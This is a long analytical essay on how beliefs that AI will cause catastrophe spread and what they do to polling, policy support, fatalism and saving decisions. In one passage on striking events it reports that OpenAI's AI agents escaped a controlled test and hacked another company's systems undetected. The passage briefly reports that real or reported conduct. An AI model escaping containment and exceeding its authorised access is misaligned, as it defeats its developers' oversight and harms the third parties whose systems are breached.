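Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to judge the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their answer. The pattern among the others could mean that people new to the arguments find them persuasive. However, respondents reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would produce the same pattern.

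The audience was also far from typical. Their median answer before the talk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, and people who attend a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched sample would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Those who stayed might have felt they were expected to give a higher answer. One of the researchers gave the talk, although anyone can watch a recording of it.

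The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group. Being asked the same question twice can change a person's answer even when nothing happens in between. Kestin and Soares could have asked a second audience the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture. If that audience's estimates had risen by two points on average, we could attribute about four of the six points to the event. Another survey a month later would have shown whether any of the change lasted. The result is decent evidence that an hour of argument can modestly raise the estimates of willing listeners, but it isn't evidence about anyone else.

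Few people will attend such a talk, but many hear about insiders who resign. Kasperson and colleagues expected resignations "in conscience" by regulators or company officials to cause particular alarm, because the public may conclude that managers are hiding the risks. Coxon's departure from Anthropic fits that description unusually well. A person who gives up a well-paid job also seems more sincere than one who signs a letter. But a resignation may convince people that a company is untrustworthy without changing their view of how likely extinction is.

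Warnings from AI chief executives are harder to interpret. Kasperson and colleagues expected the public to discount a nuclear company's press release because the company gains from reassuring people. A chief executive who warns that his industry's product could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interest, which should make him more believable. But he may still gain if the warning makes the product sound powerful or leads to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The public's view is probably mixed, because the same person can distrust the companies and take their fear as proof that the danger is real.

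### Striking events and close communities

According to Kasperson and colleagues, an accident alarms people partly because of its *signal value*, or what it seems to reveal about future dangers. A train crash can kill many people without frightening the public for long, since people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory can frighten them far more if it suggests that the operators don't understand the technology.

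In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times reports that neither company knew at first. When asked whether AI might escape human control, people could now recall a real event instead of relying mostly on films and arguments. Such an event can reasonably change people's minds somewhat, because it is evidence against the claim that developers can reliably contain their systems. But it gives little evidence about whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone or be able to.

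In a close community, a belief can spread without national news coverage. Kuran and Sunstein describe local cascades, which stay within a region, a demographic group or a circle of activists who talk mainly to one another and discount what outsiders tell them. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, adds *group polarisation*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after discussing a subject. Five friends who each put the risk at 30% might put it at 50% after an evening's discussion, because nearly every argument they heard was for a higher risk. Kuran and Sunstein note, though, that a small community can be closer to the truth than the society around it.

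Messages also change as people pass them on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues had participants pass information about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew. Similarly, "a more than 10% chance" might become "a real chance" and then "they think it will kill us". A listener who hears three versions from three friends may count them as three sources even if all of them go back to Hubinger. To see whether near certainty about AI spreads like this, researchers would have to follow a group over time and record who talked to whom, because a single poll can't show whether believers persuaded their friends or chose friends who already agreed.

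### Opinion in the summer and autumn of 2026

In 2026, the belief could spread by all four routes at once. Polls that repeat the same question should show a change if public opinion shifted a lot in response to the escape that summer, and to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The share who thought so reached 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest so far, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had a similar number, the margin of error on the difference is nearly four points, so the rise could be due to chance. In the September poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. That is a clear majority among those with an opinion, but a single poll can't show whether support for slowing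 development has grown.

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level of 40%. Among adults under 30, however, the share reached 47%, up from 30% in 2023.

Neither question is about extinction, and people can think AI is harmful for many other reasons. Gallup also found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in the same year. Their view of AI worsened more than any other age group's, and fear for their careers may explain that at least as well as fear of superintelligence.

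Even a poll about extinction, taken before and after September, couldn't show what caused any change. Too much happened within days to separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of Amodei's appeal. Opinion may already have been shifting, so part of any rise might have happened anyway. Nearly everyone could see the news, so there was no comparable unexposed group. Comparing the 69% who had followed the calls for a slowdown with those who hadn't doesn't solve this, because people who were already worried probably paid more attention.

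A survey already under way when the news breaks would be a better test of its effect. If the pollster contacts people in random order, those who answer just before the news should be similar to those who answer just after, so a jump in alarm between the two groups would be good evidence that the news caused it. Public First's poll began too late for this comparison. Re-interviewing the same people over the following months would show whether the alarm lasted.

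### What happened when a prophecy failed

The idea that believers will hold on to a prediction of doom even after it fails owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences and waited with its members.

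Neither the saucer nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster. Festinger and his colleagues reported that committed members became more convinced and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. The researchers attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who had given up jobs and friends for the prophecy could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that it had been true in some sense.

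*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compared this account with the researchers' notes, which the University of Michigan holds and only recently unsealed. It found that the group had tried to win converts well before the predicted date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent out announcements, and a magazine published the first one in September 1954, although *When Prophecy Fails* claimed that apparently nobody had printed it. The book also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a burial plot, and the book described this as part of a pattern of little outreach. But when she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, the book described it as a sign of growing fervour.

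The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers called Riecken Brother Henry and regarded him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him outside and, when Riecken appealed for help, told him, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin, visibly cheered, wrote the message about the cancelled flood. The most famous example of belief surviving failure may therefore owe a good deal to one of the psychologists who had predicted that the belief would survive.

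The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prediction. Kelly concludes that Festinger and his colleagues knew their main claims were false. A commenter on LessWrong's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out the irony that, if Kelly is right, they themselves responded to a failed prediction by promoting it.

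Kelly's case is strong on the researchers' conduct and the early recruiting, but weaker on what the followers came to believe. Most of them remain anonymous, and silence in later publications doesn't prove that someone changed their mind. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the predicted date but went on believing for years in extraterrestrial messages, which had made the date plausible to them.

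Studies of other groups mostly agree with Kelly. Hardyck and Braden followed Pentecostals who expected an apocalypse and found that they didn't preach more when it failed to come. Balch and colleagues found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced. Kelly's earlier review, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), argued that scholars had overestimated how often groups survive failed prophecies, because groups that last are easier to find than groups that dissolve, and that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Groups that based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than groups that relied on a leader's private revelations. A belief that rests on published arguments and well-known scientists might last for a similar reason, though religious cases can't establish that.

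### A forecast without a date

Martin's followers could see that she was wrong on the morning after the date she had predicted. Most people who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe haven't named a date, so no particular day will prove them wrong. Even if they reason perfectly, a long wait without a catastrophe should barely change their minds.

Suppose a woman is 95% sure that AI will destroy humanity within five years, with a 19% chance for each year. If everyone is still alive after four years, she should be about 79% sure that it will happen in the fifth (0.19 ÷ 0.24). If everyone is alive after five, her forecast has failed. Her brother is also 95% sure, but he spreads the risk evenly over a century. After ten years of survival, he should still be about 94.5% sure (0.855 ÷ 0.905). It is reasonable for his confidence to fall so little, because he had put only a 9.5% chance on catastrophe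 in those ten years.

The belief is also hard to disprove because it is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence, so a century in which nobody does would not count against their prediction. If a company announced a superintelligence and nothing terrible followed, believers could reply that the system wasn't really superintelligent, or that it was waiting for a better time to act. Either reply might be correct. To stop such replies from explaining away every result, believers would have to say beforehand which capabilities count as superintelligence and how long such a system would have to run without causing harm before they lowered their estimate of the risk.

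Some forecasts do come with a date. People who took Coxon's warning about the end of the decade as a firm prediction may be surprised to reach 2030 without a catastrophe. Judging by Martin and the Laugheads, some of them will drop the date but still expect a catastrophe. Others may stop thinking about it. Concern in YouGov's polling fell by ten points between 2023 and the end of 2024, although nothing had happened to show that the danger was gone.

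## Policy support, urgency and fatalism

Someone who is nearly certain that AI will destroy humanity may demand that governments stop it, or may conclude that nobody can. The percentage they give a pollster doesn't show which. It depends on how much difference they think a policy would make:

P(catastrophe) = P(ban) × P(catastrophe | ban) + P(no ban) × P(catastrophe | no ban).

Two people who would both tick "almost certain" when asked about catastrophe can differ widely in how much reason they have to support a ban on superintelligence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that governments will agree to a ban, and that a ban would cut the risk from 99% to 10%. Her overall estimate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 95%, and she has about as strong a reason to support a ban as anyone could have. Her neighbour also says 95%, but he has no reason to support a ban because he expects companies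 to carry on in secret, which would leave the risk at 95% either way.

A fatalist might still tell a pollster that he supports a policy, because saying so requires no sacrifice. Fatalism should therefore affect which policies people approve of less than it affects which issues they put first and what they would give up.

### Support for a pause

In Politico's September poll, 48% of US adults wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze. Even if everyone who answered "almost certain" wanted a pause, they would account for only 17 of those 48 points. So at least about two thirds of the support came from people who were less sure of catastrophe or didn't expect it.

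Since 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. That is nearly a quarter of those who saw one. Some of them may be fatalists, but others may want something milder than a pause. In the same week, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it.

The results by party suggest that being nearly certain of catastrophe has little to do with wanting a pause. Harris's and Trump's voters were equally likely to be nearly certain, yet 58% of Harris's voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump's. Harris's voters more often saw a significant risk, which may explain part of the gap. Party leaders' positions may explain some of the rest. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill that month to ban superintelligence development, and Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted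 America to lead the AI race.

Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between two approaches at a time. In that survey, 63% chose an outright ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but 66% chose mandatory safety standards over a ban.

Public First could test for fatalism with the answers it already has. If people who are nearly certain of catastrophe tend to give up, they should support a pause less often than people who see a "significant" risk. The first group had about 350 people and the second about 410, so the margin of error on the difference would be about seven points. That is precise enough to detect widespread resignation, but not a slight drop in support.

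### Do people who expect the end want drastic action?

The closest research is on people who expect the world to end, whatever the cause. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, followed by a main survey of 1,409 US adults. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main survey, so they couldn't pick the analysis with the most striking result.

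Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end of the world was near. Billet and colleagues used the pilots to develop the 25-item End of World Beliefs Scale, which also measures whether people think humans or a divine force will cause the end, how much personal control they feel over it, and whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad.

For the main survey, the researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each participant read about one randomly chosen category of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then rated its severity and said how much of its harm they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three extreme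 measures: spending 10% of US GDP on the risk (about $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

The researchers assigned the risks at random but could not assign beliefs about the end of the world, so the results are correlations. The table combines accounts from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

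| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It is close | Saw them as more severe, and supported extreme action more | Petrova |
| Humans will cause it | Saw them as more severe, and supported extreme action more | UC Irvine |
| A divine force will cause it | Supported extreme action less | Petrova |
| I have some control over it | Tolerated more risk, and supported extreme action more | StudyFinds |
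| It will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk, and supported extreme action more | Petrova |

The first row is evidence against the idea that people who expect the world to end stop caring what happens. Billet draws the same conclusion in the UC Irvine article. The relationships remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

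The links between beliefs about the end of the world and attitudes to risk are moderately strong. StudyFinds reports that these beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. A single measure would need a correlation of about 0.39 to explain 15% (0.39² ≈ 0.15). StudyFinds contrasts this with political conservatism, which explained less than 6%, but that figure is for variation in beliefs about the end, so it doesn't show that conservatism is a weaker predictor of how people see risks. The link with perceived severity is unsurprising, since someone who thinks that humans will soon destroy the world will naturally rate nuclear war or AI as a severe threat.

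The last row puzzled the researchers because people who welcome the end have little reason to want drastic measures against it. One possible explanation is that some participants tend to agree with most survey statements, which would make unrelated answers rise together. Muslim participants had the highest average scores on all five beliefs, including both human and divine causes, which could reflect this tendency but could equally reflect their theology. Another possibility is that people who hope for a better world after this one like the idea of overthrowing the present order, whatever the risk.

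Most people who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe presumably think that it is fairly close and that humans will cause it, and few would expect it to turn out well. Support for drastic action is higher among people who hold either of the first two beliefs, but lower among those who see the end as bad and among those who feel they have no control. Overall, people who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe probably lean towards urgency, but the study can't show this for AI specifically. Only about 280 people would have read about technological risks (1,409 ÷ 5), and DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) lists disinformation alongside AI in that category.

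Billet told DW that respondents also meant different things by the end of the world, including human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Nearly 29% agreed that the end would come in their lifetime, but agreement is much weaker than near certainty. If support for action rises as people become more worried and then falls among those who have lost hope, a study of the general trend could miss the fall, because those people would be a small part of the sample.

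Pandemic research gives another reason for caution about cause and effect. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world were linked to how they saw a pandemic threat and whether they meant to protect themselves. But when the researchers tried to change those beliefs experimentally, the perceptions and intentions stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that their attempts may have been too brief to shift such deep beliefs. Some other trait, such as general anxiety, may instead produce both the beliefs and the response.

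### End-times belief and climate policy

In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce reported that Americans who believed in the Second Coming of Christ were less likely to support government action on climate change. They argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices for a distant future. This reasoning could affect many voters, since about four in ten U.S. adults believe humanity is "living in the end times", according to the Pew Research Center.

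Billet and colleagues found that Evangelical Protestants tended to think both that the end was close and that God would bring it about. When the researchers measured these beliefs separately, only the belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for drastic measures. Barker and Bearce may therefore have detected the effect of believing that God will bring about the end, rather than believing that it is close.

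Both could still be right, because the policies differ. A woman who expects the world to end in twenty years has little reason to support climate spending, such as paying for sea walls that her city will need in 2080. But if she expects AI to end the world, her short horizon gives her more reason to support a pause, as long as she thinks it would delay or prevent the catastrophe.

Religious belief doesn't always reduce concern. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students, who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal of the world rather than its outright destruction.

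Believers may also find a prediction of doom easier to accept because it threatens them less. In two of the five experiments in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (2016), firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant than other people to an article forecasting humanity's end. Thinking about symbolic immortality, such as being remembered, had no such protective effect. In three further experiments, thinking about symbolic immortality made believers in a soul more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. An atheist who expects AI to kill everyone has neither form of comfort, since nobody would be left to remember him. He may be more motivated to prevent the catastrophe than a believer who expects the Rapture, but also more motivated to avoid thinking about it.

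Fatalism about climate change can also be secular. Some people accept that humans are causing the damage but think it is too late to prevent disaster. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His survey didn't test this claim, and the finding that people who think the end is close support more drastic action seems to conflict with it. Both could be true, because the survey asked what governments should do, whereas motivation concerns what people do themselves. A student may want the government to spend 10% of GDP on climate change and still see no point in attending climate meetings.

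DW similarly reports that people who feel there is no collective future are less likely to support policies such as higher taxes to cut carbon emissions. Believing that the end is near may therefore have the opposite effect from believing that the future is already lost, even though many people believe both. Pollsters could separate these beliefs about AI by asking everyone who expects catastrophe whether anything could still prevent it.

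### When fear leads to action and when to avoidance

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation of these opposite reactions in 1992. According to her theory, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If they think it is minor, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. People who think they can do something try to control the danger, while those who think they can do nothing try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the warning as manipulation.

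A leaflet warning that radon gas in basements can cause lung cancer can also explain how to order a cheap test kit, which gives a frightened reader something to do that afternoon. Headlines about AI killing everyone seldom suggest anything readers can do. Witte's theory implies that making such a headline more frightening, without adding a suggestion, could lead more readers to look away.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the theory suggests. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on frightening messages. They found that the messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they included advice that increased efficacy. They found no conditions in which the messages backfired. But most such experiments concern health, where people can usually protect themselves by getting vaccinated or giving up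 smoking. Nobody can avoid superintelligence by changing their own habits, so low efficacy may matter more for AI than it did in those experiments.

Most Americans surveyed think that society can reduce the risk of human extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk at least slightly, and 92% said yes. Even someone who thinks the risk could fall only from 95% to 94% would say yes to this question. In a later study, 67% of 568 Americans leaned towards agreeing that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century.

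Another 251 Americans rated how far various actors could meaningfully reduce the risk, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent). They gave governments an average of 5.78 and companies 4.87, but social movements only 3.99 and typical citizens 3.04. In Witte's terms, people believe that an effective response exists but doubt that they can carry it out. That would lead many people to support government action but be reluctant to spend much time on the problem.

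Billet and colleagues also found that people who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were more willing to support drastic measures, which fits the theory. But Witte predicts, more specifically, that fear increases action among people with high efficacy and fails to increase it, or even reduces it, among people with low efficacy. To test this, researchers would have to check whether believing that the end is close has a different effect on people who feel powerless, not just whether closeness and control are each associated with more support.

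### Why so few voters put AI first

In Jain's June poll, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Widespread fatalism could explain this gap, but there are at least four other explanations: people may not think extinction is likely enough to make AI a top issue, may think it is far off, may only half believe it, or may see no way to vote for a remedy.

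The first explanation works for the public as a whole. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction from any cause this century would have to be before reducing the risk became society's very highest priority, the median answer was 30%. Their median estimate of that risk was 5%, and 71% of participants set a threshold above their own estimate. Among Chinese participants, the median threshold was 40% and the median estimate was 15%. But this explanation can't account for people who sincerely believe catastrophe is nearly certain, because 95% is far above almost any threshold.

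People also don't seem to apply their own thresholds consistently. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked half of 1,000 participants to consider a risk to a city of a million people before a risk to everyone on Earth. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so more people should have put extinction first by their own standards. But it hardly changed how participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current problems, such as healthcare and homelessness.

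In a second experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh a risk's probability against its consequences also left priorities unchanged, though it reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But the untrained group in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (0.54 on a scale from −3 to 3), while the untrained group in the second leaned towards current problems (−0.68). The first group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, so what people have in mind when they answer may affect their priorities more than their estimates of the risk do.

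How the question is asked affects how much priority people give to extinction risk. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth by average rank, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranks people gave it varied more than random ranks would have (a standard deviation of 2.73, against 2.29), so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom. Any respondents who were nearly certain of catastrophe could be in either group.

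Distance in time probably explains part of the gap. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* cites two studies in which most of the people who expected humanity to go extinct thought it would take at least 500 years. Jain's question, as described, sets no date, so a voter could call extinction likely and still think it is a problem for her distant descendants. Billet and colleagues found that support for action rises as the end seems closer, which fits this explanation. But Coleman and colleagues asked about the next 100 years, and extinction still came sixth, so distance can't fully explain the gap unless people care little about anything after their own deaths.

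The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) argues, less charitably, that people who claim to believe conspiracy theories or predictions of the end often don't, and are instead absorbed in make-believe. It cites as evidence that they rely on obviously weak arguments and rarely do more than post on social media. This may be true of some of the people who told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely, but inaction alone can't show it, because a sincere believer who saw nothing useful to do would also do nothing. To tell them apart, researchers need a sign of belief that doesn't depend on political action, such as whether people give the same answer six months later or will bet on it. Support for extreme measures in Billet and colleagues' survey isn't enough either, because endorsing martial law in a questionnaire could be part of the make-believe.

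Some voters may not know how to turn their concern about AI into a vote. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either major party was better at handling AI. If neither party has a clear advantage on AI, a voter can be very worried about it and still choose a candidate on other grounds. Even people who vote on AI may have concerns other than extinction. Theusch, the truck driver, told the newspaper that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

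People also rank more immediate problems above AI. In the survey covered by Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, nearly two thirds of respondents said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other.

Jain thinks voters' priorities could change quickly once the danger no longer seems theoretical. He compares AI with abortion. Until Roe v. Wade was overturned, polls gave little warning of how badly its end would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because women in some states soon lost access to abortion, whereas an AI system that escapes a test may not affect anyone a voter knows.

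Jain's poll ended on 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and before Sanders proposed his ban. If a repeat of the poll now found that more voters put AI first while the share who called extinction likely stayed at 27%, a growing belief in extinction could not explain the change. Voters might find the danger easier to picture or the remedy easier to see, or they might be thinking about their jobs. Asking those who put AI first to explain why would help distinguish these possibilities.

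## Saving, investment and life plans

A voter who is nearly certain that AI will soon kill everyone can do little to prevent it, but she can spend money she would otherwise have saved. In theory, she should save very little. The clearest evidence that people behave this way comes from a religious group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. Two recent studies of AI and saving instead measured fear of losing work, which can lead people to save more.

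### Extinction risk as extra impatience

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. Lending costs her whatever she would have enjoyed buying today. In return she gets the $100 back with interest at a rate r above inflation, but there are three reasons for her to value that money less than money now. She may simply prefer to enjoy things sooner, which takes off ρ (rho) a year. Humanity may be extinct before she can spend it, which takes off h a year, the *extinction hazard*, meaning the rate at which she expects extinction to occur, given survival so far. She will also probably be richer next year, so an extra dollar will matter less to her. If her spending grows at a rate g, and each 1% rise in spending makes an extra dollar γ (gamma) per cent less valuable, that takes off γg. The lowest interest rate she will accept has to make up for all three:

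r = ρ + h + γg, approximately.

With fairly ordinary values of 1% for ρ, 1 for γ and 2% for g, she would lend at 3% if she saw no risk of extinction. If she does see a risk, the hazard adds to her *discount rate*, the rate at which she values future benefits less than present ones, just as greater impatience would.

If the annual hazard h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). A 50% chance of extinction within ten years means a hazard of ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 7% a year, and a 95% chance means ln 20 ÷ 10, or about 30% a year. The last column of the table counts only the risk of extinction.

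| What she believes about extinction | Hazard per year | Interest rate she requires | Value to her of $1,000 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0% | 3% | $1,000 |
| 95% within a century | 3% | 6% | $407 |
| 50% within ten years | 7% | 10% | $125 |
| 95% within ten years | 30% | 33% | 12.5 cents |

If the risk is 7% a year, each decade halves her chance of being alive to spend her savings, so money for use in 30 years loses seven-eighths of its value to her. That calculation holds only if the annual risk stays constant. If she thinks the danger will be over once humanity gets through the first ten years, a 50% risk takes away only half the value of her pension. Timing matters as much as probability, and someone who is 95% sure of extinction within a century has more reason to save than someone who sees an even chance within ten years.

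Dale, the 41-year-old bus mechanic with the retirement form, could use the same arithmetic. If he puts in $1,000 and it earns 5% a year above inflation, he will have about $4,300 at 71. At an even chance of extinction per decade, he has a one-in-eight chance of living to spend it. The contribution is then worth about $540 to him, so he would do better to spend the money now. If his employer matches the contribution, it is worth about $1,080, and saving is just worthwhile. At 95% per decade, no plausible employer match would be large enough to make saving worthwhile.

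But this treats every dollar as equally useful. The first few thousand dollars matter far more than later ones to a 71-year-old with no other money, so even a person who is nearly certain of extinction can have good reason to save something. Suppose someone has $90,000 to divide between now and old age, and γ is 1. If she is sure to survive, she should keep $45,000 for later. If her chance of survival is one in eight, she should keep $10,000, and if it is one in twenty, about $4,300.

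People already discount the future because they know they will die. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) distinguishes this risk from the risk of extinction. A purely selfish person has no reason to treat her own death and extinction differently, since she loses her savings either way. But someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself loses little if she dies before spending her savings, because her descendants will spend them. In the model, a family of constant size doesn't discount for individual deaths at all, but it discounts fully for extinction, which would kill the heirs too. If the yearly risk of death is 2%, adding a 7% yearly risk of extinction raises the selfish person's discount rate from 2% to about 9% and the family's from zero to 7%. People who save mainly for their children therefore have at least as much reason to change their plans as people who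 save for themselves.

The model also covers people who are sure of the date of the catastrophe. They should discount the future up to that date no more than anyone else does, because they face no extra uncertainty about surviving until then, but money paid after that date is worth nothing to them.

### Does more danger weaken the case for prevention?

A society that comes to think extinction is more likely may discount the future more heavily and invest less in reducing the risk, which would make extinction more likely still. This is the paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would work, since people can then support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

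That exception may apply widely, because it depends on how much people expect a measure to reduce the hazard. With a constant hazard h and no growth, a person's future is worth 1/(ρ + h) years at her present standard of living. If ρ is 1%, that is 12.5 years at a hazard of 7% and about 3.2 years at 30%. The next table shows how many years she would gain from different measures.

| Effect of the measure | Gain if the hazard is 7% | Gain if the hazard is 30% |
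|---|---|---|
| Cuts the hazard by one percentage point | 1.8 years | 0.1 years |
| Halves the hazard | 9.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Removes the hazard | 87.5 years | 96.8 years |

The paradox holds for measures that reduce the risk slightly or even halve it, but it reverses for a measure that eliminates the risk. Someone nearly certain of catastrophe might therefore refuse to pay for a modest safety programme but give up almost anything for a ban they expected to work.

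*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the same two economists (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), finds that a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the risk couldn't be cut to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. This is compatible with their other paper, which is about how much impatient people will invest rather than how much they should.

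Both results come from models. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, people who thought the end was close were more willing to support drastic action, which gives some reason to doubt that the paradox describes real people. But respondents only had to state their support, and the paradox is about how much people will pay.

### Reasons to save more

People who fear extinction by AI may also expect it to take their jobs or make its owners enormously rich, which can offset the effect of the hazard. A woman who expects AI to make her redundant expects to have less to spend in future, so g is negative for her. If she expects her spending to fall by 5% a year, she will lend at 1 + 7 − 5 = 3% even with a 7% extinction hazard, the same rate as someone who expects neither extinction nor redundancy.

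Someone who expects AI to raise everyone's income has less need to save, but if she also expects higher returns on investment, she has a reason to save more. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to her as she gets richer.

People might also save to own part of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over all human work and the wages go to whoever controls it. In the main version, households get control in proportion to the capital they own when the technology arrives, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more control. Each household saves more to increase its share, but because they all do so, no household's share grows and they gain nothing from the spending they gave up.

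In Maresca's model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect who controls AI. Capital gives its owner a claim on future AI labour as well as an ordinary return, so people will hold bonds only if the bonds pay much more. These figures are not forecasts. Maresca assumes that productivity growth jumps to 30% a year, that every household shares the timelines of people who follow AI closely, and that AI never causes extinction. Maresca accepts that most households probably don't have such expectations.

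AI shares could also serve as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half but reduces the typical household's spending by a quarter, because most of the gains go to private owners. Shares in AI companies do well after such a leap, so households in the model pay extra for them. If a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If one leap in five kills everyone, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

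The gap narrows because people can't use an insurance payout if they are dead. By the same formula, if every leap caused extinction, both kinds of share would trade at about 8.6 times their dividend. Someone nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone therefore has little reason to buy AI shares as protection, though she might buy them for the profits she expects before then. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper to a specification by Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the share prices don't depend on it.

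### What interest rates can reveal

If enough investors expected extinction soon, they would want to spend now, and borrowers would have to offer them much higher interest. Maresca builds on work by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who model AI as bringing either explosive growth or existential catastrophe. According to Maresca, they find that long-term interest rates rise when people expect such AI soon. Expecting either outcome has this effect, because people save less if they expect to be rich or to die soon.

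Low long-term rates are therefore evidence against both expectations. By the formula above, investors who thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would want a return of about 10% a year above inflation. Governments of rich countries have paid far less than that on long-term bonds in recent years. The people who own most of the world's bonds evidently either don't expect extinction that soon or don't invest as if they do.

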